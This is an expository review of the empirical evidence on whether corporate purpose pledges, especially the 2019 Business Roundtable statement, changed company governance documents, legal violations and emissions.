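# Corporate purpose pledges and whether they change conduct: the empirical record

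## What a purpose pledge is and how it could change a company

A purpose pledge is a company's public statement that it will pursue some good besides profit or serve some group besides its shareholders. Those groups are usually its stakeholders, meaning its employees, customers, suppliers, the communities where it operates, and others its business affects. Such a pledge is in tension with shareholder primacy, the view that managers should ultimately run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman gave that view its best-known wording in 1970, when he wrote, in a passage that Fortune quotes, that business has only one social responsibility, which is to increase its profits. Over the following decades, the view became conventional wisdom among American executives. In August 2019, the heads of 181 large companies signed a declaration that they would serve all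 their stakeholders, and researchers have since tried to find out whether signing made any difference.

### Four kinds of pledge

Pledges come in four main forms, which differ in how easily an outsider could show that a company had broken one. The loosest is a motto or mission, such as Google's "Don't be evil" or OpenAI's aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. People can argue for years over whether a decision breaks one of these, because the company never defined a breach.

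In a joint declaration, many companies or their leaders endorse one text, which has to be fairly general if a bank, an oil producer and a supermarket chain are all to sign it. The 2019 declaration is the leading example. The World Economic Forum's *Davos Manifesto 2020* (2019), a public statement in the same spirit by the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, describes a company as serving employees, customers, suppliers, local communities and society at large as well as its shareholders.

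A company can also write a duty into its charter, the legal document that governs it. Benefit corporations do this, and their directors must weigh a public benefit alongside profit.

Finally, a company can pledge to meet a numerical target by a set date. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase promised to spend an additional $750 million with Black, Hispanic and Latino-owned suppliers by 2025. State treasurers who objected to the promise on principle noted in the State Financial Officers Foundation's *Five Years of Failure following Redefinition of The Purpose of Corporation* (2024) that the bank reported reaching the figure two years early. But a date alone does not make a pledge strict. ExxonMobil announced in 2022 an "ambition" of net-zero emissions by 2050. *Legal Accountability for Corporate Targets on Environmental and Social Impacts* (Bédat, 2025) pointed out that the plan left out emissions from customers'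 use of the company's products, which make up about 90% of the total.

### The Business Roundtable in 1997 and 2019

The Business Roundtable is an association of the chief executives of nearly 200 of the largest American companies. It has issued principles of corporate governance since 1978. Two of its texts represent opposite ends of the debate: the white paper *Statement on Corporate Governance* (1997) and the "Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation" of 19 August 2019 (the Roundtable Statement).

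| | September 1997 | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | White paper in the association's name | Statement of about 300 words, signed at first by 181 chief executives |
| Shareholders | The "paramount duty" of managers and boards | Long-term value for them, last of five commitments |
| Other stakeholders | Their interests count because serving them serves stockholders | Each group is "essential", and the signatories will deliver value to all |
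| Conflicts of interest | Balancing the groups is "unworkable", since a board would have no criterion | No rule; the preamble calls the groups' long-term interests "inseparable" |

Signatories of the Business Roundtable (2019) statement commit to delivering value to customers and to investing in employees through fair pay, benefits and training. They also commit to dealing fairly with suppliers, supporting communities, protecting the environment and generating long-term value for shareholders. Meyer and Murray (2019) pointed out in *The End of Shareholder Primacy* that the text first mentions shareholders at word 250. It contains no amounts, deadlines or procedure for checking compliance.

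The change from 1997 is less clear than the headlines suggested. Under the 1997 statement, boards were also meant to treat employees, customers and suppliers well, as a means to stockholders' long-term gain. In the preamble on its *Purpose of a Corporation* page, the Business Roundtable said it changed the wording because the old version did not accurately describe what chief executives already tried to do "every day". By that account the signatories were mostly describing their existing practice, though they added that they were challenging themselves to do more. A copy of the newspaper advertisement for the Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019), apparently a proof, has two further sentences saying that boards owe fiduciary duties (legal obligations to act in someone else's interest) to shareholders and must keep fulfilling them. In *For Long-Term Success,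 Companies Must Deliver for All Stakeholders* (2022), the Business Roundtable explained that companies promote their shareholders' long-term interests by staying committed to the other groups, which is consistent with the 1997 statement.

The legal scholars Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, therefore find nothing in the wording that contradicts shareholder primacy. They also point out that in 1981 the Roundtable described balancing different groups' interests as an integral part of management, and that in 1990 it still wanted directors to weigh those interests carefully. Its 1997 paper leaned further towards shareholders than the texts before and after it. This history complicates the usual account, which the law firm Ropes & Gray gave clients in *Business Roundtable Broadens Scope of a Corporation's Purpose to Include Other Stakeholders* (2019),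 that the Roundtable had endorsed shareholder primacy for over thirty years.

Opponents took the change more seriously. On the day of publication, the Council of Institutional Investors (2019), a lobby for large shareholders, objected that the Roundtable Statement undercut managers' accountability to shareholders. Quartz's *Business Roundtable switch on corporate purpose angers shareholder group* quoted its response that "accountability to everyone means accountability to no one." Corporate lawyers were less concerned, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *Business Roundtable Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation Proposes New Paradigm* advised against reading the text as inconsistent with directors' fiduciary duties.

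Even the number of signatories depends on whether a pledge belongs to the company or to the chief executive who signed it. By the end of 2022 the list had grown from 181 names to 265, but Dammann and Lawrence traced these to 226 companies, because successive chief executives of one company often both appear. Other companies changed leaders without the new one signing. If the pledge belongs to the person, those companies no longer count, and the number of participating companies fell by a fifth, from 175 with their signatory still in office at the end of 2019 to 140 three years later.

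### How a pledge could change conduct

Defenders of pledges rely most on reputation to explain how pledges could change conduct. A company that lays off staff after promising to invest in its employees gets bad press for the layoffs and also looks hypocritical. Dammann and Lawrence note that newspapers covered signatories' layoffs and furloughs during the pandemic as hypocritical, and they cite evidence that chief executives care a good deal about their public standing.

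But a company can gain the reputational benefit while doing little. Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) asked people how much they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary action by companies and asked again. They varied the depth of the promise (containers with 30% or 70% recycled content) and its breadth (half of companies or all of them). They found that voluntary action could work as a corporate strategy for heading off regulation, and that breadth mattered more than depth. If that holds beyond packaging, a vague pledge signed by many companies would be a good way to do this.

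The law does little to enforce most pledges. The Roundtable Statement creates no enforceable duty, as its defenders concede. Bédat explains that American consumer law is hard to apply to promises about the future, because a regulator can test today whether a shirt is made of bamboo but not whether a company will be carbon-neutral in 2050. When New York's attorney general sued PepsiCo in 2023, partly over its statements about reducing plastic, a state court dismissed the case and found no statute that made the company liable for "aspirational statements". Even a successful suit tends to change the label more than the product. After Connecticut sued the maker of Hefty "recycling" bags, which the state's facilities could not recycle, the company removed the picture of a recycling truck from the packaging. Securities law covers only statements that would matter to a reasonable investor's decision,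 and many social pledges do not. A duty in the company's charter differs from a pledge because it changes directors' legal duties.

A pledge may also change a company through its employees. People who care about the stated purpose apply for jobs, people who dislike it go elsewhere, and employees can cite the pledge to their managers. Over some years this could shift what staff regard as normal. Dammann and Lawrence describe similar sorting among investors, in which signing a pledge attracts shareholders who favour the stated values. A chief executive who never meant to honour those values may then get less support in shareholder votes. All of this requires that applicants and investors believe the pledge at least a little.

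The remaining way a pledge could change a company is through outside monitoring by regulators, journalists, campaigners or shareholders. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied organisations that had committed to regulate themselves and found that those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. They concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, a summary of the study for general readers, emphasises regulators' attention more than their threats, and in it Short suggests that activists can supply "another set of eyeballs". Shareholders have recently applied less of this pressure. According to The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026), they filed over 30% fewer proposals on workforce, environmental and social matters for 2026 company meetings than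 for the previous year's. Some outside pressure now also opposes such pledges. In their 2024 letter, the treasurers urged the Roundtable to drop its statement and return to maximising value for shareholders.

### Decoupling

The usual name for this failure is decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy in public but leaves daily practice unchanged. For instance, a chief executive promises to be a good partner to suppliers, while the purchasing manager's bonus still depends on getting the lowest price. This can happen without anyone lying, because the promise never changed the budgets, bonuses and targets that govern people's work. The Roundtable warned of this in 1997, when it wrote that adopting a set of principles "does not itself assure" good governance.

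Bédat cites the example of the 2019 Fashion Pact, whose members committed to set science-based targets for cutting greenhouse gases by 2030. By late 2024, more than a quarter had not set basic climate targets, others were vague about how far down their supply chains the promise applied, and some had quietly withdrawn.

If a company already treats its staff well and then pledges to do so, its practice will stay the same, which can look like decoupling. Researchers who find no change after a pledge therefore need to look at the level of conduct as well as the trend.

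### When a signature carries information

A pledge that changes nothing might still be useful to outsiders if it shows them which companies to trust. Economists distinguish cheap talk, which can be false without penalty and so gives the hearer little information, from a costly signal, which has a greater downside for those who do not mean it. Dammann and Lawrence argue that the Roundtable Statement is a costly signal. For that to be true, they say, signing must have some downside, and the downside must be greater for a chief executive who does not intend to honor the text.

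Suppose, using invented numbers, that signing brings a firm a benefit of 10, in good press and easier hiring, and that being exposed as a hypocrite harms it by 40. A sincere firm has a 10% risk of exposure, since even well-meaning firms have bad years, and an insincere firm has a 60% risk. The sincere firm expects to lose 0.10 × 40 = 4, so it comes out 6 ahead and signs. The insincere firm expects to lose 0.60 × 40 = 24, so it would end up 14 worse off and doesn't sign. Observers can therefore infer that a firm that signs is sincere.

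If the insincere firm's risk falls to 20%, perhaps because reporters have lost interest, its expected loss is 8 and its net gain from signing is 2. It therefore signs, as does the sincere firm. If half of all firms are sincere, half of the signatories are too, so an observer learns nothing about a firm's sincerity from the fact that it signed.

More generally, with a benefit *B*, an exposure cost *C* and a risk of exposure *p*, a firm signs when *pC* is less than *B*, or when *p* is below *B/C*. Here the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. Signing separates the two kinds of firm only while the threshold lies between their risks. Less scrutiny can end that separation, and so can a larger benefit. At a benefit of 30, the threshold rises to 75%, and even the firm with a 60% risk signs. At a benefit of 3, it drops to 7.5%, and even the sincere firm doesn't sign. Something like this may explain what Bédat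 calls "green-hushing", where companies stop reporting climate progress for fear of fines.

Nobody has measured these quantities for the Roundtable Statement. Vague wording presumably keeps the risk low for an insincere firm, because critics struggle to prove a breach. Dammann and Lawrence describe the signal as only "fuzzy".

### Selection, commitment and how studies separate them

In the example where only sincere firms sign, signatories will behave better than other firms, but they would have behaved the same without the pledge. This is a selection effect, a difference between pledging and other firms that existed before the pledge. A commitment effect is a change in conduct that the pledge causes. An investor or job applicant who only wants to predict a company's behaviour can use either effect, but someone deciding whether to campaign for more pledges needs evidence of a commitment effect.

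Companies' own accounts rarely show whether a pledge changed their conduct. The Business Roundtable's *One Year Later* (2020) reports more than $863 million in donations to the Covid-19 response, but it does not estimate what the same companies would have given anyway or count what other companies gave.

Researchers can learn more from a matched comparison, which pairs each pledging firm with a similar firm that did not pledge. Roundtable members run very large companies, so comparing those companies with the average listed firm would partly compare big firms with small ones. Matching on size, industry and profitability removes that problem, but it can't remove differences missing from the data, such as a chief executive's convictions. A gap that remains after matching may still be due to selection, meaning the kind of firm that chooses to pledge, rather than to the pledge itself.

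A difference-in-differences study compares the change in one group over time with the change in another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that signatories went from 4 injuries a year per 100 workers before the pledge to 3 after it, while other firms went from 6 to 5. Signatories had 2 fewer injuries per 100 workers than other firms both before and after the pledge. Both groups improved by 1, so the estimated effect of the pledge is zero. If signatories had instead fallen to 2, they would have improved by 1 more than the other firms, and that difference would be the estimated commitment effect.

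This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, whether or not it was recorded. It assumes that both groups would have followed parallel paths without the pledge. A firm that signs because it has already planned a safety programme breaks that assumption and makes the pledge look effective. The pandemic, which began within months of the Roundtable Statement, affected airlines and online retailers very differently and could bias a result in either direction. Researchers can combine the two methods by matching firms first and then comparing changes, which makes parallel paths more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

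### Base rates

To estimate how likely a company is to keep its pledge, one can start with the base rate, which is the share of comparable pledges that were kept. If 30 of 100 were kept, 30% is a sensible starting estimate, which one can then raise or lower based on what is known about the company.

Deciding which companies are comparable is difficult. A company that promises to halve its emissions by 2030 could be grouped with all companies that have made purpose pledges, with those that set dated targets, or with those whose targets would cost them serious money, and the success rate may differ greatly between these groups. Most companies in a broad group will be unlike the one in question, but a narrow group may contain only three or four. Short and Toffel's finding about poor compliers is a reason to group companies by past record as well as by what they promise. Leaving out firms that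 quietly withdraw, as some did from the Fashion Pact, makes the success rate look higher than it was.

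## What signatory companies' own documents said afterwards

If signing the Roundtable Statement changed a company's purpose, the change should show up in the rules its board adopts and in its regulatory filings. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School looked for evidence of this in two successive studies. They found almost none and concluded that the chief executives had signed mostly for show. Both had already criticised what they call stakeholderism, the idea that society can rely on corporate leaders to protect stakeholders at their own discretion. They would rather protect stakeholders through laws, regulations and taxes, and they worry that pledges make such laws less likely.

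### Who approved the signature

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) reasoned in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that a chief executive who expected the Roundtable Statement to change the company would have taken it to the board before signing, since boards normally vote on mergers and major changes of strategy. They wrote to the press offices of 173 signatories and asked who was the highest-level decision maker to approve the signature.

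Forty-eight companies gave a clear answer. At 47 of them (98%), the chief executive had approved the decision to sign without a board vote, although two of the 47 added that the chief executive had consulted the board or usually did so. The board had approved the decision at the remaining company. Another 125 companies gave no usable answer. Bebchuk and Tallarita see no reason to think that boards were more likely to have voted at those companies. That seems right, since a company with a board vote to report had little reason to hide it, but the 98% figure describes only about a quarter of the companies they asked.

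The Roundtable did not dispute the finding. Its president, Joshua Bolten, told the Financial Times that most signatories believed they were already trying to run their companies this way, "so why would they need to get board approval?" The Society for Corporate Governance, which represents corporate secretaries and similar executives, gave much the same answer. Bebchuk and Tallarita took both replies as concessions that the chief executives had not expected any large change. Bolten added, however, that the text expressed an aspiration to do more.

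The same article cites the Roundtable's examples of how companies would meet their commitments. Two of the four were requests to the government, for a higher federal minimum wage and easier access to financial aid for part-time students. The others were apprenticeships and internships, and a move away from quarterly earnings guidance, neither of which obviously costs shareholders money in the long run. The Roundtable also acknowledged that stakeholders' interests may compete in the short term, but gave no example of a company putting employees or suppliers ahead of shareholders.

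### Two hypotheses and 128 companies

For the larger study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita collected by hand more than 600 documents covering all 128 US public companies that had signed in August 2019 and were still independent two years later. The companies had a combined market value of over $15 trillion.

The study compares two hypotheses. Under the "commitment hypothesis", signatories meant to treat stakeholders materially better and would have written the new purpose into their governance documents. Under the "PR hypothesis", chief executives wanted to improve their public image and reduce pressure for regulation, and expected to carry on as before.

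Bolten's account fits neither hypothesis well. If the signatories sincerely thought they were describing existing practice, their documents would stay the same, as they would under the PR hypothesis. Unchanged documents are therefore good evidence against the commitment hypothesis, but weak evidence of the signatories' motives.

### Governance guidelines

Most large listed companies publish corporate governance guidelines, which their boards approve and often update. These guidelines deal mainly with procedure, but 116 of the 128 signatories also used them to say whose interests directors should serve.

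Within two years of the Roundtable Statement, 105 of the 128 companies had updated their guidelines. Nine of these changed the wording on corporate purpose, while 57 kept wording that named shareholders as the only group directors must serve. (The 57 include Noble Energy, which Bebchuk and Tallarita elsewhere say they dropped after its acquisition, so the figure may be 56.) Apple issued its update on the first anniversary of the Statement and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders. Among the changes, S&P Global added a paragraph that presented addressing stakeholders' concerns as a way to advance shareholders' interests.

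Bebchuk and Tallarita then classified all the guidelines in force at the end of the two years, whether or not the company had updated them. They divided the companies into three groups: those whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's own board, the 25 largest of the rest, and all the others. The totals below are sums of their counts.

| Whose interests the guidelines tell directors to serve | Roundtable board members (27) | Other large companies (25) | Remaining companies (76) | All (128) |
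|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders only | 14 | 16 | 43 | 73 |
| "The company", or stakeholders as a means to shareholder value | 9 | 6 | 21 | 36 |
| Stakeholders, possibly on a level with shareholders | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| No wording on purpose | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Under Amazon's guidelines, which are typical of the top row, the board is "accountable only to shareowners". General Motors is in the second row because its directors owe their duties to shareholders and attend to customers, employees and suppliers as a way of serving shareholders. Cummins, an engine maker, is one of the seven companies in the third row, and its board's primary mission is to protect the interests of "the Company's stakeholders". But Cummins and International Paper, the two companies in that row with seats on the Roundtable's board, both used such language before 2019.

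Some of the classifications are open to dispute. Bebchuk and Tallarita put CF Industries, a fertiliser company, in the shareholders-only group, although the sentence they quote from its guidelines also sets the board a goal of assuring the company's vitality for customers and employees. Johnson & Johnson is in the same group even though its guidelines refer to the company's decades-old "Credo" about patients, employees and communities. Bebchuk and Tallarita justify this by citing later clauses that direct the board's judgment towards shareholders. A few doubtful cases don't change the main result, because nine companies would have to leave the shareholders-only group before it fell to half the sample.

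A more serious complication is that about 70% of the US signatories are incorporated in Delaware, where a judge in 2010 refused to accept a for-profit company's policy of not maximising its economic value for stockholders. Leo Strine, who was chief justice of the state's supreme court when the Roundtable Statement appeared, has written that directors may consider other groups only as a means of promoting stockholders' welfare. A Delaware board that gave employees equal standing in its guidelines would have risked legal trouble. The companies may therefore have left their wording unchanged more out of legal caution than because their chief executives were insincere.

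Bebchuk and Tallarita draw the opposite inference from the law. They think that signatories who really planned to balance shareholders' interests against those of other groups would have had to address the legal obstacle, and they fault the Roundtable for never mentioning it. That criticism of the Roundtable is too strong if its newspaper advertisement ran as it appears in the surviving copy, which mentions boards' fiduciary duties to shareholders.

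Still, the law doesn't explain everything. Delaware companies could adopt the milder wording that General Motors uses, and one corporate lawyer drafted a model bylaw in 2019 to help them do it. By 2021, seven companies on the Roundtable's board had wording of this kind, but five of them already had it before the Statement. Lockheed Martin kept a shareholders-only text even though the state where it is incorporated lets directors consider other groups' interests.

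### Replies to shareholder proposals

In 42 proposals for the 2020 and 2021 annual meetings, shareholders of 26 signatories cited the Roundtable Statement and asked the board to act on it. Many were requests for a report on whether the company's governance matched the Statement. Others were requests for specific changes, such as board seats for ordinary employees (at Amazon and FedEx) or executive bonuses tied to stakeholders' welfare (at Marriott). Bank of America, BlackRock, Chevron and Goldman Sachs each received a proposal to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), Delaware's form of benefit corporation.

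All 26 companies resisted the proposals. Fifteen asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, for permission to leave a proposal off the ballot, and 11 of those argued that they already followed the Statement's principles. Twenty-seven proposals went to a vote at 20 companies, and the boards recommended voting against all of them. Bebchuk and Tallarita's table lists 12 of the 20 boards as telling shareholders that the company already complied, though they give the number as 11 in their text. In total, 17 of the 26 companies made this argument to the SEC, to their shareholders or to both.

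JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive, Jamie Dimon, chaired the Roundtable when the Statement came out, received three of the proposals. The first asked directors to report on the changes the bank would need to make to implement the Statement. JPMorgan's lawyers told the SEC that the bank had operated by these principles before the Statement was published and still did, citing company reports from before August 2019. They wrote that the Statement "does not subject the Company to any new commitments." The SEC's staff let the bank omit the proposal.

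The following year, the lawyers answered a second proposal with a four-page chart comparing the Statement with the bank's earlier documents, and reported "virtually no difference" between their principles. The third proposal asked JPMorgan to become a public benefit corporation so that it could comply fully. The lawyers replied that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may already consider stakeholders' interests when these don't conflict with shareholders' interests, and quoted the Statement as an example. On that reading, signing the Statement doesn't entitle employees or suppliers to better treatment at shareholders' expense.

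This is the most revealing evidence in either study, but the companies had a legal motive for some of what they wrote. Under SEC rules, a company can omit a shareholder proposal from its ballot if it has already substantially implemented it. A lawyer trying to keep a proposal off the ballot therefore has good reason to write that nothing needs to change, whatever the chief executive had in mind when signing. But boards gave shareholders the same account when the proposal was already on the ballot and the rule no longer helped them. Citigroup's board wrote that it "did not view the Statement as an overhaul of its corporate purpose". Bolten had said much the same to a newspaper. The companies' replies are consistent enough that it is hard to attribute their reports of no planned change to legal tactics.

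### Bylaws, proxy statements and directors' pay

The remaining three findings are weaker. One concerns bylaws, a company's binding internal rules, which a board can amend on its own. Bebchuk and Tallarita searched all 128 sets of bylaws for words such as "stockholder", "employee", "supplier" and "community". Words for shareholders typically appeared dozens or hundreds of times in each set (378 times at the engineering firm AECOM). Only Procter & Gamble's bylaws directed the board's attention to ordinary employees' interests, in a clause authorising profit-sharing and pension plans. But bylaws mostly regulate meetings, elections and voting, so they would mention shareholders often at almost any company.

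Companies send shareholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting, and many also use it to describe their social policies. In the year after the Roundtable Statement, 109 of the 128 companies did not mention in their proxy statements that they had signed it, except where a shareholder proposal forced them to. Of the 19 that did mention it, ten added that they had long followed its principles, and none presented signing as a step towards changing their conduct. It is a little odd that so few mentioned it if the Statement was mainly a publicity exercise, though they may have wanted to impress people other than shareholders.

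Directors' pay also stayed tied to the share price. The guidelines of 70 companies called for directors to own stock or receive it as pay, to align their interests with shareholders'. None had a similar rule for stakeholders. In 2020, stock averaged 62.5% of directors' pay at the companies on the Roundtable's board and 64.4% at the other large companies. Amazon paid its directors entirely in stock. Bebchuk and Tallarita found no company that linked any part of directors' pay to a measure of stakeholders' welfare.

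The study covered only directors' pay, and executives' pay had moved in a different direction. According to the State Financial Officers Foundation letter, more than three-quarters of S&P 500 companies used diversity measures in setting executive pay in 2023. That figure covers large companies in general and doesn't show whether the Statement was the cause. But it suggests that a study of executive contracts would have found more interest in stakeholders than a study of directors' fees.

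### Whether documents are the right place to look

A company can raise wages, pay its suppliers sooner or cut pollution without amending its governance documents. A defender of the signatories can therefore object that Bebchuk and Tallarita looked in the wrong place. The two researchers answer that boards officially set out their aims in guidelines, and that pay shapes directors' incentives and shows them what the company values. This is a fair reason to expect some change in the documents if companies had planned a major shift, but it doesn't rule out smaller improvements that managers made without the board.

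A company whose documents mention stakeholders will not necessarily treat them well. Marriott's guidelines are among those that name employees, suppliers and communities, so long as serving them is consistent with the board's primary obligation to shareholders. *Return of Shameless Shareholder Capitalism*, by the management professor Christopher Marquis in The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka), recounts that when the pandemic began, the company furloughed most of its US workers while paying more than $160 million in quarterly dividends and seeking a raise for its chief executive. Marriott also cut its directors' cash fees to zero that year. An outsider could not have predicted any of this from the guidelines alone, and travel had collapsed so suddenly that even a well-intentioned company might have furloughed workers.

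The studies also lack a comparison group. Nearly all large public companies pay directors in stock, so the practice can't distinguish signatories from other companies. Without the guidelines of similar companies that didn't sign, nobody can tell whether nine changes of purpose among 105 updates is low or high. Bebchuk and Tallarita have good evidence about what signatories expected to do, but finding out whether the signatories' employees, customers and neighbours fared any better requires studies of violations, ratings and other outcomes.

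### The Roundtable's later positions

The Business Roundtable has consistently told the public that its members kept their word. On the first anniversary of the Statement, it declared that companies had "held to their commitment". Besides donations for the pandemic response, it counted more than $2.26 billion in financial commitments for racial equity and justice. These were mostly new promises, so they could not yet show that companies had kept the original one. On the second anniversary, in 2021, it repeated a sentence from the previous year's page, saying that its members had "powerfully demonstrated their commitment". JPMorgan's lawyers had told the SEC that the Statement created no new commitments, which is compatible with the Roundtable's account only if members had committed to continue what they were already doing.

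By 2024 the Roundtable was also under attack from critics who thought the Statement had changed too much. State treasurers who wrote to Bolten that August cited the finding that 47 of 48 companies had signed without board approval, but they still blamed the Statement for racial hiring targets, signatory banks' net-zero commitments and a customer boycott of Target. They listed events after 2019 but didn't compare signatories with companies that hadn't signed. They described one of their main examples, the brewer AB InBev, as following the World Economic Forum's stakeholder measures, not as a signatory.

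A 2022 study that the treasurers also cite found that managers referred to "stakeholder value" much more often after August 2019, and that they were 34 to 43% more likely to refer to it after their company's earnings had fallen short of market expectations. So the Statement may have changed how managers talked to investors even at companies that didn't change their guidelines, and some managers seem to have used the new language to excuse disappointing earnings.

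Politicians on the left were also unhappy with the Statement. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the signatories to support her bill, which would require large corporations to restructure their boards and obtain federal charters. When they did not back it, she called the Statement an "empty publicity stunt".

The treasurers' sharpest criticism was of the Roundtable's own conduct. In 2024 ExxonMobil sued two investors over a shareholder proposal for faster cuts in greenhouse gases, and the Roundtable joined the US Chamber of Commerce in a brief supporting the company. In the brief, the two groups objected to agendas "divorced from shareholder value" and, according to the treasurers, never used the word "stakeholder".

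The Roundtable took this further in a report on shareholder voting released on 23 April 2025 (Jarvis 2025, *CEOs Urge SEC To Ban Political Activists' Proxy Proposals*). The Roundtable asked Congress to bar shareholder proposals on environmental, social and political issues from companies' proxy statements (Hiar 2025, *Business Roundtable urges Trump to ax climate resolutions*). Its summary of the report, *The Need for Bold Proxy Process Reforms*, also calls for higher thresholds for submitting proposals and a ban on investors automatically voting as proxy advisers (firms that recommend how shareholders should vote) suggest. Bolten later applauded President Trump for an executive order on the same subjects. The Shareholder Rights Group and ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, wrote to the Roundtable's leaders to challenge the recommendations and ask for a meeting.

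In his column in The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka), Marquis called the 2025 report a volte-face, almost a manifesto against stakeholder capitalism. The Roundtable's position on shareholder proposals has been more consistent than that suggests. Davis Polk's *Business Roundtable Urges Improvements to Rule 14a-8 and Related Processes* (2016) records that it had already asked for limits that year, complaining that a few individuals dominated the process in pursuit of "special interests". Six months after publishing the Statement, Business Roundtable (2020) supported an SEC plan to make it harder to resubmit proposals that had won few votes. For proposals that shareholders had already voted down several times, it wanted a minimum of 30% support instead of the SEC's suggested 25%.

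The Statement does not directly conflict with this position. The chief executives promised to serve stakeholders as they saw fit, and they never offered shareholders a way to hold them to it. But a ban on social and environmental proposals would probably have kept many of the 42 proposals about the Statement off the ballot. JPMorgan, Apple and others had to explain in writing what their signatures meant because of those proposals.

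The Business Roundtable has not withdrawn the Statement. In July 2026 it still had the 2019 text on its website and presented it as superseding all its earlier statements. Boeing appeared in every version of the list of signatories up to June 2020 but was gone by July 2021. The treasurers asked the Roundtable to let other members remove their names too, and to issue a new document on corporate purpose.

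## How signatories behaved compared with similar companies

Governance documents show little about daily conduct, so researchers have also compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign. The two most detailed comparisons seem to contradict each other. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found that signatories broke labour and environmental laws more often than their peers. Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories had higher ratings for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment. The findings differ mostly because the two pairs of researchers measured different things.

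### Penalties for breaking the law

Accounting professors Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined whether signatories already treated stakeholders better than their peers did when they signed, and whether they improved afterwards. Of the 181 original signatories, they left out 23 private companies, five subsidiaries of foreign companies, and 12 others for lack of data. For the remaining 141, they compared 2018, the last full year before the Roundtable Statement, with 2020, the first full year after it.

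Their main evidence came from Violation Tracker, a database in which the nonprofit Good Jobs First records penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. Most of the labour penalties were for unsafe workplaces or underpaid wages, and most of the environmental ones came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the state agencies it oversees.

The comparison group had 3,961 other listed companies, most of them much smaller than the signatories. Raghunandan and Rajgopal adjusted for this with entropy balancing, which weights the comparison companies so that, as a group, they have the same average and spread as the signatories in market value, profitability, debt, sales growth, foreign sales and several other characteristics. Very large companies that didn't sign therefore get a lot of weight, and small companies unlike any signatory get almost none. They also adjusted for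 industry.

In this balanced sample, 54% of companies had at least one penalty in a given year. The table shows how much more likely signatories were to have one. The margins of error in the last column are calculated from the t-statistics that Raghunandan and Rajgopal report.

| Type of penalty | Signatories' gap before signing (percentage points) | Change in the gap by 2020 | 95% margin of error on the change |
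|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +21.2 | −3.4 | about ±12.5 |
| Labour | +14.3 | −2.7 | about ±14 |
| Environmental | +10.8 | +1.9 | about ±8.5 |

All three gaps before signing are statistically significant, but none of the changes after signing is. Comparing 2017–2018 with 2020–2021 gave similar results and reduced the influence of the first pandemic year. In that comparison, signatories were about 23 percentage points more likely to have a labour penalty and 16 points more likely to have an environmental one, again with no significant change after signing.

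The evidence on change is weaker than the evidence on the original gap. The estimate has a margin of 12.5 points, so signatories could have closed most of the 21-point gap, or widened it by nine points, without a detectable change. The finding is evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The environmental estimate is more precise and allows an improvement of only six or seven points.

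Most of these penalties were also small. The median fine for a workplace safety violation was under $10,000, partly because the law sets the amounts and doesn't let the safety agency raise a fine when a worker dies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant difference between signatories and peers in the more serious cases, which were major settlements over wages or discrimination, securities settlements, and SEC sanctions. The excess was in routine penalties, which may still involve real harm to workers.

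They also considered whether new chief executives had signed to make up for their predecessors' records. But signatories that had changed chief executive in the previous five years had about the same record of violations as those that had not.

### Whether size explains the gap

A company with more workplaces has more chances to be fined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every site has a 0.2% chance of a penalty each year. A company with 100 sites then has an 18% chance of at least one penalty, and a company with 500 sites has a 63% chance, although its sites are no worse. Signatories are among the largest companies in their industries, so they could be penalized more often than other companies even if they behaved the same.

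Raghunandan and Rajgopal balanced the groups on market value, which is an imperfect guide to the number of sites because a software company can be worth more than a supermarket chain. They therefore repeated the analysis, first with total assets and then with the number of employees instead, and their results held. The number of employees is a fairly close proxy for the number of sites.

If the overall rate is 54% and the gap is about 20 points, roughly 64% of signatories and 44% of their peers had a penalty in a given year. If all sites were equally likely to be penalized, signatories would need about three-quarters more sites than their peers to produce that gap. That seems a lot for companies with similar numbers of employees, so size may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

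Another 59 companies had signed by November 2022, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal also checked the 40 for which they had data. These late signers were no more likely than their peers to have a penalty, and they did not improve either. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that the original signatories had stronger reasons to sign, because they took the risk of joining before anyone knew how the public would react. They acknowledge that 40 companies are too few to show much.

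Nearly all the Roundtable's members signed on the first day, so comparing signatories with other companies is almost the same as comparing members with non-members, even after adjusting for size. The ideal comparison would be with members who were asked to sign and refused, but there were too few of them. The 21-point gap may therefore reflect the kind of company whose leader joins the Roundtable more than the kind that makes a purpose pledge.

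### Emissions, subsidies and lobbying

Signatories also emitted more greenhouse gases. Raghunandan and Rajgopal used estimates from Trucost, a data provider, of emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy. Their figures imply that signatories' total emissions were about 50% higher than those of their balanced peers. Signatories' emissions per dollar of revenue, a measure that adjusts for company size, were also higher, by about half of the sample average. Signatories and peers did not differ significantly in emissions from suppliers and customers, which are much harder to estimate.

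After 2019, signatories' total emissions fell by roughly 12 to 18% relative to their peers', depending on the calculation. This is the clearest improvement in the study, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal omit it from their abstract, where they write that signatories did not improve. They give it little weight because signatories' emissions per dollar of revenue did not fall relative to peers'. They think signatories probably produced less, rather than producing more cleanly. That is plausible for a period that includes 2020, when many companies cut output for reasons unrelated to any pledge.

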